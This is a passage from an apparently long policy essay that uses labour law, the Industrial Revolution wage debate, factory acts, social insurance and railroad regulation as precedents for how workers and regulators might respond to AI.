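- threaten or coerce workers who organise;
- set up or control a union of their own;
- hire, fire or promote people so as to discourage union membership;
- punish anyone for bringing a complaint or testifying to the Board;
- refuse to bargain with the union their workers have chosen.

If a company sacks an organiser, the Board can order it to reinstate the worker with back pay. If the company ignores the order, the Board has to ask a federal appeals court to enforce it. Breaking the law can be cheap, because the Act provides no fines for unfair practices and the company can deduct whatever the worker earned elsewhere from the back pay. The Act also left out farm and domestic workers, which excluded a large share of Black southerners.

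Many companies ignored the Act at first because their lawyers expected the Supreme Court to strike it down, as it had other New Deal laws. In April 1937 the Court upheld it five to four, in a case about ten workers whom the steel company Jones & Laughlin had fired from its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.

### What the unions changed

Income inequality in the United States fell sharply as unions grew and rose again as they shrank, but many other things were also changing. Researchers struggled to test whether unions were responsible because the government's regular household survey didn't ask about union membership until 1973. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) used old opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, that had asked people whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. It combined about 980,000 responses from more than 500 surveys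 between 1936 and 1986 with later official data.

For some eighty years, union households had incomes a fairly steady 10–20% higher than otherwise similar households. The makeup of union membership changed much more. When unions were at their largest, their members were less educated than other workers and more likely to be non-white, so the higher pay went mostly to people who would otherwise have earned little.

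Farber and colleagues then estimated what incomes would have been if union households had earned the same as similar non-union ones. By this method, the growth of unions explains about a quarter of the fall in the Gini coefficient between 1936 and 1968, and their decline explains about a tenth of its rise from 1968 to 2014. Two other methods give 14–17% and 35% for the earlier fall. By all of these estimates, other causes explain most of the change.

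To get closer to cause and effect, they used two national policies that affected some states much more than others, the Wagner Act and the federal government's support for unions at firms with defence contracts during the Second World War. They estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in union membership lowered the share of income going to a state's richest tenth by about six points. Because they had data from only 47 states and the decades were very unusual, they advise "extreme caution" in applying the result to other periods.

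### Did law create union strength, or recognise it?

Perhaps the Wagner Act merely confirmed what strikers had already won. General Motors recognised the United Auto Workers in February 1937, after workers had occupied its plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days. U.S. Steel signed an agreement with the steelworkers' union in March. The Supreme Court had not yet upheld the Act when the two companies made these concessions. The growth of British unions after 1906, when employers had no duty to bargain, also supports this view.

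But American workers had struck on a large scale before and lost. About 350,000 steelworkers walked out in 1919 and went back to work without winning union recognition, and national union membership fell from about 5 million in 1920 to under 3 million in 1933. Farber and colleagues found that the states where the two policies had the most impact had seen more strikes since at least 1914, but those strikes had generally failed. Workers there built lasting unions only during the ten years or so from 1935, when the federal government briefly took their side. The share of households in unions roughly doubled during the Second World War. Military orders for the Korean War, which came without a similar push for unions, had no such effect.

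This is good evidence that the law mattered, but it can't fully separate the law's effect from that of strikes. Farber and colleagues measure the Wagner Act's impact by counting the members unions gained through both the Board's elections and large strikes for recognition. Politics also helped the strikers at Flint. Earlier governors had often used troops to break strikes, but Frank Murphy, Michigan's newly elected governor, sent the National Guard to keep order and refused to use it to clear the plants.

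Most plausibly, strikes made it expensive for employers to refuse workers' demands, and the government's attitude determined whether strikers could hold out long enough for that expense to matter. In Britain, where workers had votes and strong craft unions before they had secure legal rights, the law mostly removed obstacles. In American mass industry the law did more, and without it the strikes of the 1930s might well have failed like the one in 1919. This precedent supports optimism about AI only if workers' absence is costly to employers and the government is willing to help workers or at least stand aside.

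### The right survives, the membership does not

Congress cut back the Wagner Act in 1947 by passing the Taft–Hartley Act over President Truman's veto. The new law banned the closed shop, in which an employer agrees to hire only union members, and most secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures firms that do business with the employer it is fighting. It also let states pass "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that make workers pay a union to keep their jobs.

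Union membership peaked at nearly 30% in 1955, according to an article carried by the history site Bunk. That was eight years after the Taft–Hartley Act, so the timing fits poorly with the popular view that the Act caused the unions' decline. Farber and colleagues also found that right-to-work laws had no robust effect on membership. The ban on secondary boycotts may have done more harm, since it made it harder for strong unions to help weak ones. Jobs also moved from unionised factories to offices and shops, and employers became better at resisting unions. The Supreme Court had allowed employers to replace strikers permanently since 1938, and more of them did so after President Reagan fired over 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

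In 1983 unions had 17.7 million members, or 20.1% of American employees. By 2025 they had 14.7 million, or 10.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The rate was 32.9% in the public sector but only 5.9% in private firms. Unions have recently recovered a little. The Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025* reports that they represented 16.5 million people that year, the most in 16 years, including some who were not members.

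Most private-sector employees still have the core right that Congress granted in 1935, to choose a union and make their employer bargain with it. Their formal rights have shrunk fairly little since the 1950s, but they have lost a great deal of actual influence. Union membership was also lowest in some of the industries where AI can do much of the work, at 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services.

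### Bargaining over AI

Where unions remain, they have begun to win rules on AI. One of the broadest agreements covers Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, and a group of unions representing 62,000 of its workers. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, it gives workers a say at every stage, from choosing which problems AI should solve to designing the tools and training staff. In the text agreed in August 2025, the two sides also commit to timely communication about technology that changes jobs. The AI terms were apparently easier to settle than the rest of the contract. Kaiser Permanente (2026) reported that the final agreements came only after two work stoppages, including a five-week strike in California and Hawaii.

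Film and television actors won a more specific limit in 2026. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, agreed to a four-year contract under which studios may use a wholly AI-generated performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the union expects this wording, backed by arbitration, to restrict such performers to a handful of cases. The effect will depend largely on what arbitrators accept as additional value, including whether a lower cost counts.

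Other contracts protect jobs directly. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University rules out layoffs from union-represented positions "as a direct result" of using generative AI (quoted in a guide by the American Federation of Teachers, AFT 2026). The university could still leave posts empty when people retire, or blame a layoff on falling enrolment. A bookshop in Washington, D.C., accepted a stronger clause, which allows AI to enhance employees' work but not to replace or displace them. That contract covers seven people, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.

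Public sector unions in Ontario have also pushed for AI protections in contract talks, but Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as evidence that employers are resisting.

These agreements show that collective bargaining can still influence how employers use AI. But each one binds only the employers that signed it and lasts only a few years. A studio or hospital with no union can automate as it likes and undercut those that have one. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends bargaining for whole industries at once, which would reduce that problem. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, calls for Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that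 would make it easier to form a union and harder for employers to retaliate. Unions would have to win that vote with a membership rate about a third of what it was in 1955.

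## How long did workers wait for better wages, factory laws and social insurance?

While spinning machines and steam engines spread, few British workers could vote, their unions were insecure, and their pay grew more slowly than their output. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book accused English industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery.

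Allen thinks the pause in wage growth resulted from the way Britain industrialised. New machines raised the profit rate from about 10% to over 20%. Most saving came out of profits, so owners had to get richer before the country could build enough mills and machines to make full use of the inventions. By the middle of the century investment had caught up, and wages then rose along with output. Other historians blame bad luck, especially poor harvests, the wars with Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. If Allen is right, wages could stall again whenever a new technology needs heavy investment.

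### What historians disagree about

Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* and found a smaller gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on which prices are used to adjust wages. A mill owner compares wages with the price of cloth, which was falling fast, while a worker compares them with the price of food and rent. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44%. Wages rose by 40% when adjusted for the prices of everything Britain produced, but by only 27% when adjusted for the cost of living.

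In Allen's data, labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. Crafts estimates that it rose from 56% to 60%, and that profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents. He concludes that workers gained little mainly because output grew slowly. Steam power added almost nothing to productivity before 1830.

Crafts's argument largely clears the industrialists of taking the workers' share, but workers still waited almost as long for better wages. Even on his figures, real wages rose by only 12% in the fifty years to 1820. His argument also weakens the optimists' precedent, because adapting to a slow change doesn't show that a society could adapt to a fast one.

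Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth rather than to machines. With more workers on the same amount of land, each additional worker added less to output, which held wages down. This may not be very reassuring about AI, since adding millions of AI workers could also hold wages down.

Estimates of wages also vary. Gregory Clark's figures show a rise of about 47% between 1780 and 1840, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's show 35%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either. Historians usually estimate yearly earnings by multiplying a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked. *Unreal Wages?*, by Humphries and Weisdorf, instead uses the pay of men hired by the year, and argues that the usual guess is too low for the industrial revolution. If so, workers earned more partly by working more. Gallardo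 Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, estimates that people worked roughly 2,500 hours a year in 1760 and 3,200 in 1850, or 48 and 62 hours a week if they worked every week of the year.

A man's wage often had to support a family as well. Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2022) calculate in *Beyond the male breadwinner* that a moderately sized family with two healthy parents could live respectably without sending its children to work. Families with many children often could not, and neither could those whose father had died, left or been injured. Such families became more common in early industrial England.

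The evidence on health is mixed. Koppl (2024) reviews it from an optimist's point of view in *On Democracy and Capitalism*. Life expectancy at birth in England rose from about 34 years in 1761 to 41 in 1831, fell below 40 by 1851, and returned to 41 by 1871. Crowded industrial cities were deadlier. By one estimate, life expectancy in provincial cities fell from 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, but by another it fell by only about a month.

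Average height, which reflects childhood food and illness, fluctuated until it began to rise steadily among men born from the 1840s onward. Most of the measurements come from military recruits, and shorter men may have become more likely to enlist as taller men found better jobs, so heights probably fell by less than the records suggest. Koppl argues that industry kept a fast-growing population alive, which was an achievement but doesn't mean that each worker became better off.

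Gallardo Albarrán combined pay, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into one measure. It fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, then rose by about 0.7% a year until 1850.

The dispute continues. In December 2025, an IMF magazine article (2025) presented Allen's account as the basic pattern. The same month, Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, called the story of a fifty-year wait "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". Atkinson's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, campaigns for faster innovation. Most of the disagreement now concerns the years from 1800 to 1840, since few historians doubt that wages rose clearly after that.

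Averages also hide the losses of the workers who fared worst. Handloom weavers earned 276 pence a week in 1805 but 75 by 1830, as power looms took over their work. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

In a June column for the Financial Times, O'Connor (2026) argues that wage data from the Industrial Revolution are a poor guide to AI. Workers then had no universal suffrage, legal unions or welfare state, so there is little reason to expect wages to behave the same way now. This is a fair point in the optimists' favour. O'Connor also cites the historian E. P. Thompson, who observed that some of the bitterest conflicts of the period were over issues that no cost-of-living index measures, such as health, working hours and child labour.

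### Why factory laws needed inspectors

Parliament began limiting children's hours in cotton mills long before the limits had much effect. An Act of 1802 set a maximum of twelve hours a day for pauper apprentices, poor children sent by their parishes to work in the mills. In 1819 Parliament banned children under nine from cotton mills and extended the twelve-hour limit to all those under sixteen. It left enforcement to unpaid local magistrates, many of whom knew the mill owners socially. Until 1825 a mill owner could judge cases under the 1819 Act. Parents who complained risked their own jobs as well as their children's.

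The Factory Act of 1833 limited children aged nine to twelve to nine hours of work a day in most textile mills, and those aged thirteen to seventeen to twelve hours. It also created four inspectors, paid by the central government, who could enter a mill, question the workers and fine the owner. Four men couldn't watch some 3,000 mills, and England had no general register of births until 1837, so doctors had to judge children's ages by their appearance. Even so, the share of cotton workers under thirteen fell from about 13% in 1835 to 5% in 1838. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli has argued that better machines were already reducing the demand for small children, in which case the law only sped up the decline.

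The inspectors also sent regular reports to the government, which gave reformers evidence that mill owners could not easily dismiss. In 1844 Parliament required owners to fence dangerous machinery and extended the twelve-hour limit to women.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 cut the maximum working day to ten hours for women and for teenagers under eighteen in textile mills. Many men gained too, because most mills couldn't run without the women and teenagers. Some owners responded by working people in relays, so that inspectors couldn't tell how long anyone had been at work. In 1850 a court ruled this legal. Parliament then fixed the times of day when mills could employ women and teenagers, but gave the owners an extra half-hour in return.

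Mill workers had campaigned for these laws since the early 1830s through "short-time committees" in Lancashire and Yorkshire. Koppl thinks industrial earnings made such movements possible. He relies on the historian Emma Griffin, who read over 350 working-class autobiographies and found that the people who entered politics nearly always lived in growing industrial areas.

But few mill workers could vote, so they needed allies in Parliament. Lord Ashley, an evangelical aristocrat, led their cause there for years, and John Fielden, who steered the 1847 bill through the Commons, owned cotton mills himself. Many Tory landowners supported it out of religious or paternal feeling, and some also wanted revenge on manufacturers, who had helped bring about the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 and so exposed landowners to foreign competition. By 1847 a slump had put many mills on short hours, so the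 new limit looked less costly than it would have in normal times.

Some manufacturers had their own reasons to want regulation. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that owners of steam-powered mills favoured the 1833 limits on working hours because they hurt water-powered rivals, which needed to run long hours when the rivers were high.

Textile workers won shorter hours partly because rich people quarrelled with each other. Optimists who rely on this precedent should expect similar quarrels among the people who profit from AI.

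### The Poor Law of 1834

The Parliament that sent inspectors into the mills also made life harder for people without work. Many parishes had been topping up low wages or supporting unemployed people at home. Under the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, able-bodied adults who wanted help were supposed to enter a workhouse, where officials separated husbands from wives and tried to keep conditions worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Spending on poor relief in England and Wales fell from £6.3 million in 1834 to £4.0 million in 1837. Many local officials kept giving relief at home, which was cheaper and avoided filling the workhouse whenever the mills closed. Anyone who accepted poor relief could lose the vote, and this rule largely survived until 1918.

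The commission that designed the law had collected evidence that many people couldn't find work. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* analyses the commission's survey of parishes. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14% reported no work for women and another 34% reported little or irregular work. In 1770 hand spinning had employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, nearly all of them women and children. Machines destroyed this work within a few decades. In 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

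Institutions can adapt in ways that hurt the people a technology displaces. In 1834 many of the men who paid for poor relief could vote, but the women who had lost their spinning work could not.

### Insurance from above and below

Germany created the first national system of social insurance in the 1880s, and Britain and the United States followed decades later. The German government was trying to suppress socialism at the time. In 1878 it had banned socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers, although socialists could still stand for parliament.

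| Law | Whom it first covered | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Germany 1883, sickness | Most industrial workers | Workers two thirds, employers one third |
| Germany 1884, accidents | Workers in factories, mines and other dangerous trades | Employers |
| Germany 1889, old age and disability | Most wage earners | Workers and employers equally, plus a state subsidy |
| Britain 1911, sickness | Nearly all manual workers and other low-paid employees | Workers, employers and the state |
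| Britain 1911, unemployment | About 2.25 million workers in trades such as building and shipbuilding | Workers, employers and the state |
| United States 1935, old age | About half of all workers | Workers and employers equally |
| United States 1935, unemployment | Mainly workers at firms with eight or more employees | Employers, in most states |

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, hoped that workers who expected a pension from the state would be more contented and easier to govern. His social insurance failed to weaken the socialists, whose vote rose from about 312,000 in 1881 to 1.4 million in 1890. The insurance lasted, though the pension began only at seventy, an age few workers reached.

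German workers gained protection but not control of the government. They elected most of the board members who ran the local sickness funds, which gave them some influence over their own insurance, but no election could remove the chancellor. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, one possible reason workers gained protection without control is the frequent threat from a well-organised left. In 1934 the Nazi government abolished the elected boards but kept the insurance.

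In 1900, German workers had better social insurance than British workers but lower real wages and less influence over their government. A government in the age of AI could offer its citizens a similar bargain, but it might have less reason to than Bismarck did, since he needed his people as workers and soldiers.

British workers had more influence over their insurance because most working men could vote by 1911, and the governing Liberals were competing with the new Labour Party for their support. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, had visited Germany to study its system. He promoted sickness insurance to the public as "ninepence for fourpence" because a man paid fourpence a week, his employer threepence and the state twopence. Ministers also worried about the health of the workforce and army recruits, many of whom had failed medical examinations during the Boer War. The scheme gave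 insured workers a doctor and sick pay, but did not cover medical care for their families.

The Great Depression wiped out many Americans' savings, and a retired doctor named Francis Townsend built a mass movement demanding $200 a month for everyone over sixty. President Franklin Roosevelt offered a much more modest plan. He insisted that workers pay part of the cost through a tax on their wages because, as he later explained, "no damn politician" could then scrap the programme. This helped solve the commitment problem, since people who had paid in would feel they had earned their pensions and would punish anyone who took them away. But the old-age scheme, like the Wagner Act, excluded farm and domestic workers, and therefore most Black workers.

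### How many working lifetimes?

Any estimate of the wait depends heavily on the starting date. Spinning machines began to spread around 1770, but steam power made little difference to the economy before 1830. The table uses an assumed working life of forty years.

| Gain in Britain | Approximate date | Working lifetimes after 1770 | Working lifetimes after 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising real wages | 1840 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
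| Limits on hours in most large factories | 1867 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Sickness insurance for most workers | 1911 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The later starting date makes sense for judging steam, but it leaves out the hand spinners, who had lost most of their work by then. The earlier date may make the wage record look worse than it was if Clark's more optimistic figures are right. Germany was faster. Its factories and railways spread mainly after 1840, and it had all three kinds of insurance by 1889, little more than one working lifetime later.

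The gains came very late for children who entered the early British cotton mills. A girl who started work at ten in 1790 would have been 67 when Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act, and her grandchildren would have been old before there was any sickness insurance.

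## Who gained from the regulation of the railroads?

Many of the Americans who complained about railroads in the 1870s could vote, unlike most of the British mill workers who campaigned for shorter hours. They were mainly farmers and merchants who wanted lower freight rates. They had much less leverage than strikers, because a farmer who refused to ship his wheat lost a year's income while the railroad lost a few carloads. They used their votes instead, and by 1910 a federal agency could tell the country's largest companies what to charge. Historians and economists still disagree about whether this agency mainly served the railroads or their customers.

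### Why a shorter journey could cost more

A railroad has to pay for land, track, bridges and stations before it carries anything. Carrying one more carload then costs little, so the railroad gains from extra freight at almost any price above that small cost. Railroads that competed on the same route, such as those between Chicago and the Atlantic ports, kept undercutting one another. Most small towns had only one railroad, which charged them much more.

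In one Illinois case, the Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of freight from Peoria to New York. It charged $65 to carry the same weight from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer.

Reformers wanted to ban railroads from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line. To see what such a ban can do, suppose a railroad runs from a city through a farm town to a port. Its track and stations cost $1,200 a day, and hauling a carload to the port from either place costs another $10. A rival also serves the city, so the railroad can charge only $15 a carload there, and it carries 100 carloads a day. The town has no other railroad and ships 40 carloads a day at $35 each.

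| What the railroad does | City rate | Town rate | Daily profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges what it likes, before the ban | $15 | $35 | $300 profit |
| Cuts the town rate | $15 | $15 | $500 loss |
| Charges $25 in both places, but its rival stays at $15 | $25 | $25 | $600 loss |
| Charges $25 in both places, and so does its rival | $25 | $25 | $750 profit |

In the third case the railroad loses all its city freight, and in the fourth it keeps 90 carloads. The rival has a reason to raise its rate if it has captive towns of its own, because it would have to give those towns any discount it gave the city. The town then saves $10 a carload and the railroad more than doubles its profit, both at the expense of the city's shippers.

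Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) set out this logic mathematically in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. In their model, the ban always lowers rates for captive towns. It raises long-haul rates unless competition is so fierce that no railroad expects to influence the price. Railroads' profits can rise or fall.

### From state laws to a federal commission

Farmers organised through the Grange, an association founded in 1867, and often allied with merchants. By 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin had passed "Granger laws", which limited freight rates or set up commissions to do so. Wisconsin went furthest, setting rates that an account reproduced in *The Effects of the Granger Acts* calls "quite unremunerative". The state largely repealed its law in 1876.

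The railroads challenged these laws in court and lost. The leading Supreme Court decision, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), concerned nine firms that had together fixed the price of storing grain in Chicago. Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that the public may control a business "affected with a public interest", and that anyone who feared abuse by legislators "must resort to the polls, not to the courts". Justice Stephen Field objected that the same reasoning would let a legislature fix house rents.

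The states soon lost much of this power. In 1886 the Supreme Court decided the Gilman shippers' case, *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, and held that only Congress could regulate trade between states. Illinois could still control the rate from Cairo to Chicago, but not the rate for any part of a journey to New York.

Congress filled the gap the next year with the Interstate Commerce Act, after considering more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The Act required "reasonable and just" rates and made railroads publish them. It banned secret rebates to favoured customers and "pools", in which competing railroads shared out their traffic or revenue. It also restricted charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one.

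The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose five members could call witnesses and inspect companies' books. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Excerpts from the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* shows that anyone, including a farmers' society, could complain to the Commission by brief written petition. This was a gain in formal rights, since a farmer no longer had to sue a railroad at his own expense. But the Commission had to ask a court to enforce its orders, and the courts were often hostile.

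| Date | What changed | Effect on the Commission's power over rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | It could investigate a rate and order a railroad to stop charging it, but needed a court to enforce the order |
| 1897 | Two Supreme Court rulings | It could not set future rates, and competition usually excused a higher charge for a shorter haul |
| 1906 | Hepburn Act | It could set maximum rates after a complaint, and railroads had to obey unless a court stepped in |
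| 1910 | Mann–Elkins Act | It could suspend increases in advance, railroads had to justify them, and the short-haul rule regained its force |

In 1898 the Court also ruled that judges could strike down state rates that denied a railroad a fair return on its property. Waite had told the railroads to seek relief from voters, but by 1898 they could usually win in court.

Farmers and shippers kept pressing Congress, and President Theodore Roosevelt's support helped them win the Hepburn Act. The railroads soon felt its effect. The eastern lines asked for a general rate increase of 10% in 1910, and the Commission refused it the following year. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* reports the writer Phillip Longman's view that the Commission's handling of such requests showed "the limits of useful government regulation". Even if Longman is right, the Commission's refusal to give powerful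 companies the increase they wanted is good evidence that ordinary shippers had gained influence.

### Fewer crushed hands

Safety regulation is easier to judge than rate regulation, because nearly everyone agrees on what would count as success. Brakemen usually had to stand between two freight cars to join them, guiding an iron link into place as the cars came together. They stopped trains by running along the roofs and turning a hand brake on each car. Inventors had developed automatic couplers and air brakes by the early 1870s, but a railroad gained little from a new coupler until other companies' cars had one that matched. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required the whole industry to adopt both devices by 1898, a deadline the Commission extended to 1900.

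According to the Commission's accident reports, 433 railroad workers died and over 11,000 were injured while coupling cars in the year to June 1893. By 1902 yearly deaths from coupling had fallen by more than half, although the railroads employed about a third more people. The law did less to reduce other dangers. Total deaths among railroad workers rose from about 2,700 in 1893 to about 4,500 in 1907 as the industry grew, and the rate per thousand workers fell only from 3.1 to 2.7.

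The rule was a clear but limited success. It was simple, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at a car. It also helped larger railroads that had already bought the equipment, because their competitors now had to buy it too.

### Did the railroads want to be regulated?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad managers were an important force behind federal control. They had tried to end price wars by forming pools, but members kept cheating, and only the government could punish the cheats. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian account, quotes a federal official who reported in 1879 that most managers favoured a confederation of railroads "under governmental sanction and control". But the 1887 Act banned pools, which is a difficulty for Kolko's argument.

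In 1971 the economist George Stigler turned suspicions of this kind into a general theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. Governments can benefit an industry, for example by fixing prices or keeping out new competitors. If a rule costs each of ten million households a dollar and ten companies share the proceeds, hardly any household will notice, but each company gets a million dollars and has good reason to lobby for the rule. Stigler therefore expected industries to seek regulation from the start, not just to corrupt it later.

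In one test, he examined the weight limits that states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits were looser where trucks threatened the railroads less, as he predicted. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks, so a large group of small producers could also get favourable rules if it had enough at stake.

Gilligan and colleagues think that both shippers and railroads gained from the 1887 Act. In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), they explain it as a bargain between the two chambers of Congress. Shippers from captive towns were strong in the House of Representatives and railroads were strong in the Senate, and neither chamber could pass a law without the other. The House wanted strict rules enforced by courts, while the Senate preferred a commission with more discretion. The final Act had both a commission and a ban on pools.

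Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, doubt that railroad economics explains how Congress voted on regulation. In July 1886 the House chose the stricter bill by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederate states backed it 57 to 4, while nearly all New Englanders opposed it. On the three closest votes, measures of local railroad and farm interests correctly predicted 73–81% of members' choices. Members' positions on a general left–right scale, based on their whole voting record, predicted 91–94%. The South's hostility to big northern companies seems to have mattered more than who paid which freight rate. But that hostility was partly economic, since northern investors were buying up southern railroads, so the result doesn't rule out the influence of economic interests.

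Share prices offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's stated motives. Gilligan and colleagues searched monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for unusual gains at the time of the *Wabash* ruling and of the Commission's first decisions on short hauls. Shares in coal companies, which often depended on a single railroad, gained about 16%. Five groups of railroad shares gained between 2% and 13%. The gains were larger where railroads had been earning high returns, a sign of captive customers. They were no larger where pools had been failing, which counts against Kolko's explanation. However, the study covers only two events, and later tests found that railroad shares lost some of their gains when the Commission began to interpret the short-haul rule. The railroads may therefore have gained for some other reason.

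Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that the Act raised railroad share prices, and that the prices fell when courts cut back the Commission's powers in the 1890s. Investors apparently thought the railroads were better off with a stronger regulator, even though the companies' lawyers were fighting it in court.

The evidence on freight rates supports the same conclusion. Gilligan and colleagues report that short-haul rates fell after 1887 and long-haul rates rose moderately. In *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs*, Blonigen and Cristea (2013) compared gaps in wheat prices between American cities with those between European ones. They found that the Act had no effect on the average cost of transport but made it much less volatile, which suggests that the Act helped railroads avoid price wars. Captive towns probably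 gained in the early years, but so did the railroads, and shippers in the big cities paid for much of those gains.

### How the Commission changed sides

The strongest evidence of capture comes from after the First World War. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington 1952) attributes this capture to the Commission's need for political allies. Before the war, farmers, shippers and presidents had supported the Commission against the railroads. Its success weakened that alliance, because shippers lost interest in politics once the worst abuses had ended. Farmers also lost political influence as people moved to the cities. The Commission still needed someone to defend its budget and powers, and it needed the railroads' cooperation to do its daily work.

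Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general and led the legal attack on the Pullman strikers in 1894, advised the railroads in the 1890s to accept the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

In 1920 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return, and let it set minimum as well as maximum rates. Differences in farm prices between states had been narrowing for decades, but they widened between the wars, largely because of this law. Railroad companies benefited in the 1920s and their workers in the 1930s.

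Trucks then began to take the railroads' freight. The Commission admitted in 1932 that there was "substantially no demand" for regulation to protect truckers' customers from high charges. Pressure for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted the government to stop truckers from charging too little. Sixty years after the Granger laws, the main farm organisations opposed regulating trucks, which were a cheaper way to move crops. Most truckers opposed it too, but Congress put trucking under the Commission in 1935.

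Congress put barges and coastal shipping under the Commission's regulation in 1940. The number of ships in the Atlantic, Gulf and Pacific coastal trades fell from 235 in 1939 to 78 in 1949. Huntington attributes the decline to the war, railroad competition and the Commission, which let railroads keep low rates on routes where ships might have competed. When President Truman tried to put the Commission under a chairman of his own choosing in 1950, railroad witnesses dominated the hearings and the Senate rejected the plan by 66 votes to 13.

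Huntington relies heavily on who praised the Commission and who complained about it. That evidence can't show that any particular decision was wrong, but the pattern is hard to explain if the Commission was still impartial. It is also a warning for anyone designing an AI regulator, which would probably depend on AI companies for technical knowledge long after the public had stopped paying attention.

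### Abolition

In 1952 Huntington recommended abolishing the Commission as an independent agency, but Congress did not do so until 1995. According to Massa's *Surface Freight Transportation* (2001), opinion turned only as the railroads declined and policymakers began to trust competition more. By then many truckers had changed sides, because the licences they had once resisted now kept out newcomers. Their main association and the Teamsters union fought to keep the rules.

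The Commission began to loosen its controls in the late 1970s. In 1979 it freed rail shipments of fresh fruit and vegetables from regulation, as the Cato Institute's *Rail Truck Reform Record So Far* describes. Congress removed most controls on railroads and trucks in 1980. Inflation-adjusted rail rates then fell sharply, and the largest railroads merged into a few giants. Congress abolished the Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a smaller board.

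Scribner (2013), in *Slow Train Coming*, reports that bulk shippers in the West and Midwest, some of whom have only one or two railroads to choose from, still accuse the railroads of charging monopoly prices. Scribner, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, calls the accusation "baseless".

If adaptation includes remaking institutions that have stopped working, the deregulation of 1980 counts as much as the Hepburn Act. But the Commission restrained the railroads effectively for only about a decade before the First World War, and then spent much of the next sixty years limiting the railroads' competitors. An optimist who cites the Commission's founding as a success should count those later years too. They also show that people can lose influence over a regulator without losing any legal right, since farmers could still file complaints in 1950 as they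 could in 1910. The financial rules of the 1930s weakened differently, as banks found ways around them and Congress repealed some.

The safety rules lasted better. Congress moved them to the new Department of Transportation in 1966, and American freight cars must still have automatic couplers.

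## Did the financial rules of the 1930s last?

By the 1920s the American stock market had outgrown its rules, much as the railroads had fifty years earlier. In 1867 New York brokers began using the stock ticker, a telegraph machine that printed share prices on paper tape. By 1929 about 1.5 million people had brokerage accounts, many of them far from New York. No federal law required companies to disclose their finances to investors. Many states regulated share sales, but promoters could avoid a state's law by selling by post from outside the state. The New York Stock Exchange was a private club that made its own rules.

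The crash of October 1929 followed years of speculation with borrowed money and was not itself a technological event. The stock ticker mainly added to the fear. On 24 October it ran about four hours late, so people across the country sold shares without knowing the current price. Congress eventually responded with several rules, some of which have lasted much longer than others.

| Rule | Problem it addressed | What became of it |
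|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance, 1933 | Runs on sound banks | Still in force |
| Separation of commercial and investment banking, 1933 | Banks selling risky securities to their own customers | Weakened from 1987, largely repealed in 1999 |
| Limits on deposit interest, 1933 | Banks gambling in order to pay high interest | Mostly gone by the mid-1980s |
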